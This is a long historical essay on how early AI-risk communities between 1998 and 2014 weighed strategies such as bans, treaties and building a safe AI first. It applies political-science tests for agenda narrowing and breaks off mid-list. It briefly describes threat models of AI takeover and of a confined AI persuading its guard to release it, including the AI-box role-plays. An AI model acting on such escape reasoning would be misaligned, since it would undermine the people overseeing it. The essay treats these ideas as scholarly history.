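# How early AI risk debates narrowed which safety strategies seemed reasonable

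## What were the early debates about AI risk, and which strategies were possible?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that machines far more capable than people will escape human control and cause human extinction or some other permanent disaster. The worry is older than computers. Luke Muehlhauser, then director of a research institute devoted to the problem, collected early statements of it in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012). The first is from the novelist Samuel Butler, who wrote in 1863 that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world" and that every one of them should be destroyed. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) traces the modern worry to cybernetics and transhumanism. In cybernetics, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned of the dominance of the machine in 1960. Transhumanism is the movement that hopes to overcome ageing,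 death and other human limits through technology.

Until the 1990s such remarks were scattered. Then a small circle of people, mostly on mailing lists and blogs, began to argue continuously about the danger and what to do about it. They worked out the first strategies between about 1998 and 2014. Many of them came to believe that the first project to succeed would determine the outcome for everyone, and that laws, delays and treaties were therefore useless or even harmful.

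### The people and their forums

The Extropians were transhumanists based in California, and their mailing list opened in 1991. Troyan (1997), in *Re: Extropian cult listing*, quoted a reference site's description of them as a "mini-cult" of fewer than 500 members. Boyd Kane, who built a browsable archive of the list and described it in *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, counted about 130,000 messages from 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, or about 45 a day. The messages covered Mars, cryonics, nanotechnology and politics as well as AI.

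In September 1998 the economist Robin Hanson organised a debate there about an essay by Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist. Vinge had predicted a "Singularity", a point at which superhuman intelligence makes further progress too strange for people to foresee. The participants included Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher then working on his doctorate in London, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had not gone to university and turned nineteen that month.

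In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) announced a restricted list for people who hoped to bring about the Singularity "as fast as possible". Its rules sent any discussion of "whether a future is desirable in principle" back to the Extropians. So the first group he organised around the Singularity aimed to hasten it, and he became worried only later. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he realised at some point between 2000 and 2003 that a superhuman AI would not necessarily follow human morality.

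The first email on his next list, SL4, went out on 6 February 2000. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale Yudkowsky had devised to rate how startling people find a future technology. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, described it as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, and he held its first online chat on a server lent by the Extropians' institute. The community was small, and the hosts of its chat room boasted of a dozen or more people at any hour.

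On 27 July 2000 Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel founded the Singularity Institute. Until 2006 they gave its purpose on tax forms as to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Friendly AI was Yudkowsky's name for AI whose goals are reliably good for people. The founders thus set out to build the AI themselves, rather than study the danger or lobby about it. The institute was slow to raise money. In the winter of 2005–2006 the investor Peter Thiel matched donations up to $100,000, and in May 2006 the institute held the first Singularity Summit, at Stanford. The press release for the 2008 summit, which Fox (2008) forwarded to the SL4 mailing list in *Singularity Summit 2008 open for registration*, advertised Intel's chief technology officer and Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. In January 2013 the organisation renamed itself the Machine Intelligence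 Research Institute (MIRI).

The academic branch was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Bostrom founded at Oxford University in 2005 with money from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur. Ough recounts in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that one of Bostrom's earliest hires was Anders Sandberg, a fellow Swede and Extropian. Sandberg (2024) recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that in its early years the institute had only three salaried researchers besides the director and focused heavily on the ethics of human enhancement. AI became a main research subject only around 2011. The staff reached about 40 just before the pandemic, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

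FHI also started Overcoming Bias, a group blog about rational thinking, in November 2006, with Hanson and Yudkowsky as its principal writers. In the last two months of 2008, the two argued there at length about how suddenly AI would arrive. Yudkowsky's posts then formed the basis of a community site, LessWrong, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's own blog. LessWrong's *history of less wrong* dates the change to February 2009, while contributors to the EA Forum put it in early March.

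The same few people were active across the early organizations and forums. Hanson was a research associate of FHI, Bostrom advised the Singularity Institute, and Yudkowsky spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophes. Wei Dai, who ran a philosophical mailing list, told its members in *everything-list and the Singularity* that FHI sponsored LessWrong and that Yudkowsky effectively "owned" it. Because so few people were behind these forums, an argument that persuaded three or four of them could reach nearly everyone thinking about the subject.

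### The vocabulary

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans at nearly all mental work. A system that outdid the best physicists, programmers and negotiators at their own jobs would qualify. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, was not a superintelligence because it could only play chess.

In an intelligence explosion, AI systems improve AI systems, and their abilities grow rapidly. The British statistician I. J. Good described the mechanism in 1959 and named it in 1965. Once engineers have a good enough machine, he wrote, "it can be put to work designing an even better machine", and the better machine can then do the same.

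Takeoff is the rise from roughly human to far superhuman AI. A fast takeoff lasts days or months and a slow one lasts years or decades; early writers called these "hard" and "soft", as Vinge did in the 1998 debate. Vinge's example of a mind that thinks a million times faster than a person illustrates a fast takeoff, since such a mind would get through a year of thought in about 32 seconds. Hanson's reply to Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, illustrates a slow one. Finney (1998), in *Singularity*, suggested that problem-solving might speed up as computers supplied thousands and then millions of times more thinking power than humanity. Hanson answered that, at its existing rate of growth, computing power would double perhaps every two years, which works out to a thousandfold rise over two decades. Vinge ranked a "very hard takeoff" as the most likely outcome. His second guess was no Singularity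 at all, because programmers would never master complex software, and he called such betting foolish.

A first-mover effect exists when the future depends mainly on whichever AI first crosses some threshold of ability. D. F. Jones depicted it early, in his 1966 novel *Colossus*. In the novel, the United States and the Soviet Union race to build superintelligent computers, and one computer improves itself enough to take control of the planet.

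Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage" means a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. The United States had an enormous lead as the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but it did not come to rule the world.

Bostrom uses the term "singleton" for a single decision-making power that governs the world and has no effective rival. It could be an AI, a dictator or a democratic world government. In 1966, the British writer C. M. Cade described one kind of singleton, in a passage that lukeprog reprints. Cade expected any major nation that let a superior machine guide it to rise to world domination. He thought other nations would copy it or submit, until there was "a single supreme central authority".

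None of these ideas strictly implies the next. Two projects could go through a fast takeoff in the same week and hold each other in check, and a leader with a decisive strategic advantage could decline to use it.

### What a worried person could have chosen in 2000

At least eight strategies were possible, and several could be combined. Yudkowsky later sorted such strategies by how many people must cooperate. One group can carry out a local strategy by itself, a majoritarian strategy needs most actors to cooperate, and a unanimous strategy needs all of them to cooperate.

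- Ban it. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, proposed relinquishment in *Wired* magazine in April 2000: people should decide not to develop certain dangerous technologies at all, intelligent robots among them. A ban would need every capable country and company to comply for good, and some way to find secret work on ordinary computers. It would also need a public ready to give up the benefits, and the Extropians were not ready. In the Extropy Institute's *Support our future*, the organisers of its Extro-5 conference granted that AI had dangers but presented the event as part of a "cultural counter-offensive" against messages of doom.

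- Delay it. A delay asks for less, because it ends. But it has to slow the leading projects together, or the careful ones simply fall behind, and somebody has to use the time well. Good hoped in 1970 that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980, and wanted an association for the purpose. The roboticist Hans Moravec put the case against waiting in 1988: a culture that grows slowly stays exposed to plagues, asteroids and other disasters that better technology might prevent.

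- Regulate it. A government would need a legal definition of dangerous AI, something that inspectors could measure, officials who understood the measurements, and penalties large enough to matter. In 2000 the thing to regulate did not yet exist. National rules also stop at the border, so a determined project could move.

- Agree treaties. Governments would have to accept common limits and check on one another, as they do with nuclear weapons. Missiles are easier to count than programs. A treaty would also have to remove the fear that Cade described, since a state that expects its rivals to hand decisions to a superior machine has a strong reason to do so first.

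- Build a safe one first. This was the Singularity Institute's plan, and it needed nobody's permission. It did need money, exceptional programmers, a lead over less careful competitors, and a solution to the problem that Good had set in 1959, of giving machines "the aim of serving human beings". The group would have to get that solution right before it switched the system on, and outsiders would have to trust a handful of people with everyone's future.

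- Build only limited systems. Developers could stop at narrow tools, or at an "oracle" that answers questions and cannot act. The limits would have to hold, and no developer could give in to the temptation to remove them. Vinge argued in 1993 that confinement would fail, because the prisoner could think of "helpful advice" that happened to set it free. Yudkowsky tried to show as much in his AI-box experiments, in which he played a confined AI and used typed conversation to work on a volunteer guard. The guard released him in each of the first three, in 2002 and 2005. Three role-plays prove little about real machines, particularly as he kept the conversations secret.

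- Spread power among many systems. If many owners had AIs of similar ability, no single one could dominate, much as competing firms and states restrain one another now. Progress would have to be gradual enough for followers to keep up, knowledge and hardware would have to spread widely, and the systems would need laws or markets to hold them to their bargains. Damien Sullivan, in the same 1998 debate as Finney, thought that something of the sort already existed. Companies and markets, he wrote, produce things that no single mind can understand.

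- Enhance humans first. Drugs, genetic changes, links between brains and computers, or "uploading" (copying a brain into software) might let people keep pace with their machines. The biology would have to mature before AI did, and enough people would have to use it. Vinge listed such "intelligence amplification" in 1998 as a separate road to the Singularity, probably a slow one at first. FHI worked on the ethics of cognitive enhancement from 2006. By 2010, Sandberg recalls, its likely effect over the coming years looked minor beside AI and other catastrophic risks.

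### Timeline

- 1965: I. J. Good publishes *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* and names the "intelligence explosion".
- 1991: The Extropians mailing list opens.
- 1993: Vernor Vinge publishes *The Coming Technological Singularity*.
- September 1998: Hanson, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others debate Vinge's essay on the Extropians list.
- February 2000: SL4 begins.
- April 2000: Bill Joy calls for relinquishment in *Wired*.
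- July 2000: Yudkowsky, Atkins and Stoeckel found the Singularity Institute.
- 2005: Bostrom founds the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.
- November 2006: Overcoming Bias begins.
- November–December 2008: Hanson and Yudkowsky debate the speed of takeoff.
- February 2009: Yudkowsky starts LessWrong.
- January 2013: The Singularity Institute becomes MIRI.
- July 2014: Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*.
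- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- March 2023: An open letter from the Future of Life Institute calls for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.
- November 2023: The British government hosts the first international AI safety summit.
- April 2024: The Future of Humanity Institute closes.
- August 2026: Leading AI developers place the world at the threshold of the singularity, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026).

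## How can one tell that a debate narrowed the options?

In 2000, a person who worried about AI could choose from at least eight strategies. The Singularity Institute backed one, building a safe system first. A handful of people cannot pursue eight plans at once, and some of the eight may have deserved rejection, so this choice alone does not show that the early debate went wrong. To show that a debate narrowed the options, a historian needs evidence that people dropped a credible strategy for some reason other than its faults. Political scientists have looked for such evidence in arms control, small-town government and biotechnology, and most of their methods also work on mailing lists.

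### Expert communities

An epistemic community, as Haas (1992) defined it in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special journal issue on the subject, is a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. Its members may come from different disciplines, but they share:

- values, which give them a reason to act;
- causal beliefs about what produces the problems in their field and which policies would help;
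- standards for judging what counts as knowledge;
- a common policy enterprise, meaning a set of practices that they direct at those problems in the belief that people will be better off.

A profession may have the last two without the others. For example, economists who disagree about what causes unemployment do not form an epistemic community on that subject, even though they belong to the same profession.

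Such communities gain influence when officials are uncertain. A minister who knows nothing about the ozone layer has to ask an adviser, whose answer reflects the adviser's view of the world. Haas expected the effect to be greatest when a government regulates something for the first time, because early advice sets the pattern for later cases. He mentions the Norwegian oil ministry, which in the 1970s applied its existing safety rules for tankers to offshore rigs.

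The early AI circle met only part of this definition. Its members shared hopes for technology, and many shared causal beliefs about superintelligence, but few had recognised expertise and no government was asking for their advice. The term fits their successors better. Ahmed and colleagues write of an "AI safety epistemic community", and Kalish (2025), in *Existential Risk*, finds many of the same attributes in the movement between 2015 and 2024.

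The closest precedent is nuclear arms control, which Adler (1992) studied in *The emergence of cooperation*. In the 1950s, people who wanted to reduce the nuclear danger mostly called for disarmament. A group of American strategists, including the economist Thomas Schelling, argued instead that two enemies can bargain about weapons while remaining enemies, because both want to avoid a war that neither intends. If each side fears that the other could destroy its missiles in a surprise attack, each has a reason to fire first. Missiles that can survive an attack remove that reason, but missile defences can bring it back, because a country that could shoot down a weakened retaliation might risk striking first.

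Adler argued that leaders had no nuclear war to learn from, so strategists' theories and models shaped what leaders expected. The strategists' ideas reached the American government and then the Soviet one, and in 1972 the two countries signed a treaty limiting missile defences. Like nuclear war, superintelligence was something nobody had seen, so abstract arguments about it carried unusual weight.

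The strategists made nuclear arms control thinkable and helped to push complete disarmament aside. Haas lists arms control among the cases in which experts framed an issue early and obtained their preferred outcomes "to the exclusion of others". Complete disarmament remained an official aspiration, but negotiators spent their time on limits. The case is also relevant to the claim that treaties about dangerous technology are hopeless, since an idea from seminars and summer studies became an agreement between hostile superpowers within about twelve years. Some people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much AI safety work, have taken the strategists as a model. A post on the movement's forum, *Linkpost the emergence of cooperation*, described them as "in many ways similar to the EA community".

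Haas set out a procedure for demonstrating a community's influence on decision makers. The researcher identifies the community's members, works out their beliefs from early publications, speeches and interviews, and traces what they did and whom they persuaded. The researcher then looks for credible outcomes that the community's influence ruled out, and then for other explanations of what the decision makers did. Haas also wanted comparisons with countries and organisations where the community was not active, and with the years before and after.

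Those comparisons are hard to find. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) found that the idea of epistemic communities had not developed much since 1992 and that most research covered groups of scientists, one case at a time. The early AI debates are also a single case. The nearest thing to a comparison group is people outside the circle who considered the same danger, such as I. J. Good and Bill Joy.

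### How issues stay off an agenda

Agenda-setting is the process of deciding which problems and solutions receive serious attention. In *The Semi-Sovereign People* (1960), the American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider argued that every organisation has a "mobilization of bias", meaning that its rules and habits make some conflicts easy to raise and others difficult. Yudkowsky's 1999 mailing list for Singularitarians had such a rule, which sent doubters away. Every list needs a topic, and doubters could still use the Extropians' list, but a subscriber who favoured relinquishment could not argue for it among the people who were organising to build the technology.

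*Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) defines a non-decision as what occurs when values, customs or power keep a grievance from ever coming up for decision. This differs from a decision to do nothing, in which people have at least considered the question. The paper's example comes from a study of a small town that the researchers called Springdale. School administrators there had serious complaints but kept quiet, because they knew that the town's leaders held rural values and settled everything by unanimous vote. An observer could not see the non-decision itself, but could see both the complaints and the customs that discouraged raising them.

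Bachrach and Baratz also distinguished several reasons people comply. They imagined a Southern town whose white residents obey a court order to desegregate. Officials obey because they fear punishment, which is power. Some moderates find the court's reasoning sound, which is authority. Other residents follow the people they most respect, which is influence. The majority conform while barely aware that there is anything to decide.

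A mailing list subscriber may stop defending regulation because he has read a good argument against it, because he admires the people who scorn it, or because he expects the moderator to end the thread. Bachrach and Baratz called it "false" authority when people assume that a good argument stands behind a claim and none does. Newcomers to a list can encounter this because old members often say that somebody refuted an idea years ago.

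The concept of a non-decision has serious weaknesses. Wolfinger (1971), in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, pointed out that nobody had done field research explicitly on non-decisions, not even Bachrach and Baratz, who introduced the concept, and that much of the necessary data was impossible to get. He also thought their later definition had become too broad to be useful. Their 1970 book counted as a non-decision any decision that thwarts a challenge to the decision maker's interests. Wolfinger objected that, by this standard, a decision maker commits one every time he wins. Their study of Baltimore counted both conservative appointments to city boards and liberal majorities on city task forces as non-decisions. Even Springdale was less closed than it looked, since its village board gave way when a local club gathered enough support for a proposal.

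Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, argued that the concept of a nondecision mixes covert control with a general bias that nobody directs. In the early AI debates, evidence that members of a small circle had similar tastes is therefore not evidence that anyone set out to suppress a proposal.

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) helps to explain why rejected ideas come back. Kingdon described three streams that run largely independently. In the problem stream, a disaster or a new statistic draws attention to an issue. In the policy stream, specialists circulate proposals and discard those that look unworkable, too expensive or contrary to accepted values. The politics stream consists of elections, public mood and pressure from organised groups. A proposal has its chance when the three streams come together, which Kingdon called a policy window. A plan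 for airline safety might be ignored for ten years and then become law, unchanged, a month after a crash. So one cannot judge how good a proposal is from its long neglect or its sudden success.

### Technology as a choice of paths

Andy Stirling, a researcher on technology policy at the University of Sussex, studied the same problem in new technologies. In *"Opening Up" and "Closing Down"* (2008), he objected to the persistent belief that technological progress follows a fixed course. As Parotte and colleagues explain, he and his co-authors distinguish appraisal, in which people gather knowledge to inform a decision, from commitment, in which they make it. Any commitment closes down some options, but Stirling argued that established interests frame the appraisal itself so that few options are left to compare.

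*Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience* (Stirling, 2012) describes technology as a series of branching choices that become hard to reverse. Its examples include the QWERTY keyboard and the light-water nuclear reactor. It also argues that large seed companies prefer hybrid and genetically modified crops because these let them protect their profits. Methods that would let farmers select and save their own seed receive less attention, though they may be just as feasible. When people describe such a field as a race, they ask how fast to go and who is ahead. *Towards innovation democracy?* (Stirling, 2014) argues that they should also ask "which way?", "what alternatives?", "who says?" and "why?"

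He also warned against treating uncertainty as if it were risk. With a risk, people know the possible outcomes and can put reliable probabilities on them. Under uncertainty they have no firm basis for the probabilities, and different reasonable assumptions lead to different answers. Vinge was judging under uncertainty when he ranked a "very hard takeoff" as the most likely outcome. A group that holds such a view can still ask which plan would be best if the view were wrong. If its members never ask, one contestable estimate has settled the choice of strategy.

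Stirling's examples do not show that the early AI writers were mistaken about a race, because a keyboard cannot decide everyone's future, however many people use it. If the first superintelligence really would decide everyone's future, "who is ahead?" would be one of the most important questions to ask.

### Four tests

These ideas lead to four questions about any strategy that the early debates set aside.

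One test is whether the neglected proposal was specific enough to judge. A critic can say little about a proposal to "regulate AI" unless it names who must act, what they must stop or report, how anyone would check, and how long the rule lasts. In Kingdon's terms, specialists cannot assess whether a plan is workable until somebody has worked it out. But neglect can also cause vagueness, since few people will spend months on the details of a plan that their friends consider hopeless. A vague proposal should therefore be compared with the favoured plan at the same date. In July 2000, for example, the Singularity Institute had a goal but no design that an outsider could have checked.

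One test is whether a proposal was answered with reasons or ignored. A good answer shows where the best version of the proposal fails. A joke does not count, and a reference to an earlier refutation counts only if that refutation exists. Silence is hard to interpret because busy people leave most posts on a crowded mailing list unanswered. It is evidence only if posts of similar length and quality on other subjects regularly got replies.

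One test is whether a rejected strategy faced the same burden of proof as the favoured plan. Suppose a critic rejects a treaty because one secret project could defeat it. A secret project could also defeat a plan to build a safe AI first, by finishing sooner. The critic may have a good reply, for instance that a treaty slows only the projects that obey it and so makes the secret one more likely to win, but then has to show how much more likely. It is also unfair to demand that a treaty work perfectly while accepting a one-in-twenty chance of success for the alternative. The two plans may even be compatible, since a treaty that delayed dangerous AI by five years would give the builders of a safe system five more years to work.

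When a strategy that was set aside returns to the debate, one can check whether the evidence changed, or only the people and the politics, by looking for a new fact that bears on the original objection. If critics said in 2000 that inspectors had nothing to measure, and inspectors later acquired something to measure, the evidence changed. If supporters won a hearing with facts that were already available in 2000, the audience changed. Often both change together, as when the release of a powerful AI system gives researchers new evidence and also frightens voters.

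### When a group is right to drop an option

The rival explanation, which has a good deal in its favor, is that the early writers dropped regulation, delay and treaties because these were bad options. Any group that thinks about a problem for years ought to discard most of its first ideas, and a group that reopened every question each month would get little done. The early writers argued in public, and Hanson and Yudkowsky, two of the most prominent, disagreed at length. The group also had little money and no influence over governments, so for a dozen people, a plan that needed ten programmers was clearly more feasible than one that needed the United States and China to cooperate. A short dismissal on a mailing list may also refer to a long argument that regular readers already knew.

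Each test can come out in favour of either explanation.

| Test | Favours a sound rejection | Favours narrowing |
|---|---|---|
| Specific enough? | Critics asked for details and supporters had none | Supporters gave details and critics attacked a vaguer version |
| Answered with reasons? | Critics met the best version, and some supporters changed their minds | Critics relied on ridicule, status or a refutation that nobody can find |
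| Same burden of proof? | Critics put the same objection to their own plan and had an answer | An objection sank one plan and nobody raised it against the other |
| What changed on its return? | New facts removed the original objection | Supporters succeeded with arguments and facts that already existed |

When people revive a proposal using its old arguments, it may have been good all along, or it may be a bad idea that has become fashionable. The only way to tell is to judge whether the original objection was sound. An option could also have been bad in 2000 and good in 2023, in which case both the people who rejected it and the people who revived it were right.

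The tests assess how a group reached its view, and a group can reach a correct view through a poor process. If everyone laughed at treaties in 2001, and treaties were hopeless then, the laughter did no harm at the time, but it could do harm later if people kept laughing after the facts had changed.

Wolfinger's objection means that evidence must be able to disprove the claim of narrowing. The claim would fail if most of the specific proposals in the archives drew reasoned replies, the critics held their own plan to the same standard, and the proposals came back only after new facts had removed the objections. Evidence for narrowing would be the opposite pattern, repeated across many threads and several writers, not just one rude reply.

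### What the archives leave out

The surviving record is large and uneven. The Extropians had agreed to keep their early discussions private, and publishing them would require permission from everyone involved. The public copies begin in 1996. For years, the website hosting them was set to keep search engines from indexing them, so a later writer who searched for an old argument would not have found it. This may explain some claims that an idea was new or had never been answered.

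Public lists also over-represent people who write a lot. Boyd Kane's count of about 130,000 Extropian messages averages 65 per author, but if twenty people had written 2,000 each, they would account for nearly a third of the total. A count of messages for and against regulation might then reflect how much those twenty wrote rather than how common each view was. Counting authors is better, and counting distinct arguments is better still, but neither captures subscribers who read everything and never posted, or those who left because they disliked the tone.

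The surviving record includes almost no conversations with donors or companies. For example, no mailing list archive contains anything Peter Thiel and the Singularity Institute's staff said to each other about strategy when he matched its donations. A proposal that met with silence online may therefore have received a careful answer in private, and one that seems to have lost on its merits may have lost because a donor disliked it.

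Websites create a further problem, because their owners can revise or delete them. One LessWrong comment about Bostrom's then-forthcoming book has an update from January 2014 that gives a new publication date. The commenter labelled the change, but other edits may be unlabelled, so a page may contain views added years after the date at the top. Dated emails are safer evidence of what someone believed at the time, and saved copies of old web pages can sometimes show what changed. Interviews fill some gaps, but people asked in 2026 about a debate in 2001 know what happened later, which may affect what they remember.

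### A worked example

The following post is invented, as are the replies to it. Suppose that a subscriber wrote this to a mailing list in 2001:

> Governments license nuclear reactors. They should also license any AI project that uses more than a thousand processors, and inspect it every year until its builders can show that it is safe. If America, Europe and Japan agreed, that would cover most of the big machines.

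Suppose also that the post drew two replies. One person wrote that bureaucrats cannot even define intelligence, and that whoever ignores the licence will win, so people should work on Friendly AI. The other joked about the post office.

A coder might mark the proposal "mostly specific". It gives the governments, the projects, the yearly inspection and when the rule ends, but omits the penalty and any method for finding a hidden project.

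The remark about defining intelligence does not apply, because the post proposed counting processors. The remark about evasion identifies a real gap in the proposal. The joke does not answer the proposal. A fair code for reasons is "partly answered", with a note that the author never got a reply about the processor count.

The critic applied the burden of proof unequally, because he did not consider that a project that evades the licence could also beat the Friendly AI team. He could have argued that licences would slow the careful teams most, but he did not, and the coder should not supply that argument for him. The coder should search the critic's other posts before deciding, since he may have made the argument there.

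The last test uses a later document. If a similar proposal appeared in 2023 and described how inspectors could now locate large collections of processors, new evidence would have answered the objection about evasion. If it only repeated the 2001 argument with more signatures, the people and the politics would have changed rather than the evidence.

This thread would count as weak evidence of narrowing. To find out whether it was typical, a researcher would choose the search terms and write down the codes before reading, then collect every thread the terms found. Two people would code the threads separately and compare their results. They would also code threads about the favoured plan in the same way, because if every proposal on the list got one hasty objection and a joke, that response to licences would not show a particular bias against them.

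## Why did a belief in first-mover effects make slowing down look pointless?

In the invented thread about licences, a critic objected that whoever ignores the licence will win. Real members of the early circle believed this too. The belief predates their mailing lists and began with fears of a race to build nanotechnology, at a time when people expected AI to protect them from that danger.

### The race for nanotechnology

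K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, popularised the idea of molecular nanotechnology, in which tiny machines called assemblers could build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. In *Engines of Creation* (1986) he predicted that a technology race would produce both assemblers and advanced AI. The "leading force" in that race would probably gain a temporary but overwhelming military advantage. If automated engineering systems worked a million times faster than human engineers, a country that had them for one year would gain the equivalent of a million years of engineering. Drexler wrote that between rivals with such tools, a lag of a single day could be fatal.

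Drexler then considered ways to stop the race. Individual scientists could refuse to do the work, but others would carry on. Voters could persuade their own government to suppress the research, but only in countries where voters have power, so if they succeeded, they would hand the lead to a more repressive state. He saw some sense in giving up nuclear weapons unilaterally, because an enemy cannot use bombs to occupy a country or rule its people. But he thought an aggressive state could use nanotechnology and AI to seize and rule even "a nation of Gandhis".

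He thought a verifiable worldwide ban was more promising, but still almost impossible. Nuclear weapons need rare isotopes, so negotiators can specify what a treaty forbids. Nanotechnology and AI develop in small steps from ordinary biochemistry and computing. Each step brings medical, military or economic benefits, so negotiators would have no natural place to set a limit. Inspectors can also find reactors and missiles, whereas replicators are microscopic and software is intangible. Nobody could be sure that "some hacker in a basement" was not about to make a breakthrough. A great power could try to impose a ban by force, but it would have to conquer countries with nuclear weapons and then watch the whole world forever.

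The AI circle later repeated most of these objections, but Drexler thought delay could still be useful. He wanted "selective, intelligently targeted delay" to postpone threats until people were ready for them, and he thought pressure from activists would be essential. He also rejected a secret all-out effort, because the Soviet Union would find out and might attack while it still could. In his plan, the democracies would keep a large enough lead to proceed with caution. They would use the time to build "active shields", automated defences that could not be used to attack, and would invite the Soviets to take part. Someone could therefore expect an overwhelming first-mover advantage and still see uses for delay, international agreements and cooperation.

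Drexler's readers were familiar with the story of the race by the 1990s. In one scenario in *Policy and Prospects*, a chapter of his later book *Unbounding the Future*, Japan leads, and Europe and the United States race to catch up. Military strategists work through the possible wars and "come away shaken".

### A plan to finish by 2010

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) argued that AI had to be developed before nanotechnology. "To avoid losing," he wrote, "we need to outrace nanotechnology." He proposed building a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a person but could repeatedly redesign itself, using each gain in intelligence to make the next. The target date was 2010, preferably 2005.

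He chose the target by estimating when each technology would arrive if progress continued at its current rate and none of the other technologies arrived to speed it up.

| Technology | Yudkowsky's estimate |
|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | 2010, or earlier |
| AI | 2020 |
| Uploading | 2040 |

On these estimates, nanotechnology would come ten years before AI. Yudkowsky thought a determined effort could close the gap, because AI was easy to invest in and relatively easy to speed up. He ruled out uploading because he expected it thirty years after nanotechnology and thought it would be harder to speed up. He described the dates as his "best guesses", and he had recently moved the nanotechnology date earlier, from about 2012, because of reported breakthroughs and large investments.

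Yudkowsky expected the arrival of nanotechnology to be a catastrophe. Powerful organisations would develop its military uses as fast as they could, try to keep it from everyone else, and use it for blackmail or attack. He projected that nanotechnological weapons would destroy the world if nobody intervened. He admitted that he found it "difficult to visualize the specific descent into chaos" and that he did not know what stages the technology would go through, but he was confident enough to conclude that people could not be picky about what kind of Singularity they got.

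Given those beliefs, slowing AI down was a mistake, because every year of delay gave nanotechnology another year to arrive first. The plan therefore called for supporters to be ready to oppose any attempt to regulate AI, and to evade the regulations if opposition failed. Yudkowsky mentioned moving the project to Australia or, if necessary, China. He had already dropped the idea of running the final program across the internet, mainly because it would be a tempting target for regulators and protesters.

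This hostility to regulation came before any argument that regulation would make AI itself more dangerous. In 1999 Yudkowsky named nanotechnology as the technology most likely to wipe out humanity and AI as the best way to prevent that, though neither had arrived by 2010. By 2001 he had also supported this conclusion with an argument that did not depend on nanotechnology, in which careless AI projects could be the dangerous competitor.

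### Regulation, relinquishment and selective support

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) is a book-length proposal for designing a safe AI. Its policy chapter marks regulation and relinquishment with a minus sign and "selective support" with a plus.

The case against waiting starts from computing power, which was doubling every couple of years. Yudkowsky asked readers to picture a line showing how intelligent a researcher must be to build an AI. The line falls as computers improve, because brute force can replace insight, and somebody builds an AI when the line reaches the best existing project. The intelligence needed for a theory of Friendliness does not fall in the same way, because that problem depends on understanding rather than processing speed. Only brilliant people can build an AI early, and they have the best chance of making it safe. Later, any good hacker may be able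 to build one, and eventually somebody might do it by accident.

Yudkowsky also predicted that safety work would take relatively little time. He expected even a project in a great hurry to spend at least ten times as many programmer-hours on the rest of the AI as on Friendliness. Caution would therefore affect a team's speed less than differences in money or talent might. He made an exception for a world with a huge surplus of computing power, where a project that skipped the safety work would finish ahead of the others. In that world, he thought humanity might survive ten leading projects but not a hundred.

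Yudkowsky's main objection to regulation was that officials would enforce the wrong ideas. Nearly every proposal he had heard involved making some feature of an AI "unbreakable" or "nonremovable", like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. He thought such rules treated the AI as a captive enemy, when the aim should be an AI that wants to be Friendly. He also thought a committee would find these rules plausible and might forbid better designs as loopholes. In his view, a review board could help only if it was more competent than at least one leading project, and that benefit would have to outweigh the trouble it caused everyone else. He preferred to rely on the smartest researchers tending to run the most advanced projects.

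A Friendliness law would also be hard to enforce. Inspectors could not check whether programmers had been honest with themselves while teaching an AI its values, whereas they can check whether a nanotechnology lab has encrypted a device's blueprint, one of the safety guidelines of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation. Yudkowsky compared such a law to one requiring programmers to write modular code, which is built from cleanly separated parts. Programmers who did not understand the idea would write code that only looked modular. He also feared that politics would lock in a young theory, including his own, while it still needed improvement. And he objected on principle to people who think having a bright idea entitles them to power over others.

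Some of these specific reasons are strong, but they mostly concern laws that prescribe how to design an AI. A government can also make projects report what they are doing, limit their size or make them wait, all without a correct theory of Friendliness. The objection about modular code does not apply to a rule based on the number of machines. The idea that the best researchers will lead is also not very reassuring if a rich and careless company can hire them. Yudkowsky partly conceded this when he wrote that, if money mattered more than talent, safety would depend on how widely AI researchers accepted a workable theory of Friendliness.

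He began his discussion of relinquishment with Bill Joy's use of the word "we". If "we" could decide not to develop AI, he wrote, "we" could more easily end world hunger. He argued that, at most, the United States and most other countries would adopt a ban. Computers would keep improving, bringing AI within reach of countries that had not signed, then factions, then a lone hacker in a basement. Halting the improvement of computers would be even harder, and he challenged anyone who thought it possible to abolish nuclear weapons first, as a test case.

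Yudkowsky thought that even a failed campaign for a ban would do damage. If people came to regard all AI research as irresponsible, researchers would be less willing to listen to a theory of how to do it safely. If the campaign won a ban in some countries, projects would go into hiding, open discussion of Friendliness would stop, and groups less likely to care about it would take the lead. In his view, supporters of delay would have to argue that gaining a few more years was worth letting a faction or state that ignored the ban build the technology first.

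Selective support means trying to speed up the technology one prefers. Its great practical advantage is that each extra programmer or donation helps a project at once, whereas a campaign for a law achieves little until it has enough votes. The Singularity Institute was also already doing this, through its own project and its efforts to persuade other projects to adopt Friendly AI.

### The argument in steps

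With nanotechnology left out, the reasoning of 2001 has six premises and a conclusion:

1. Somebody will build a superintelligence sooner or later.
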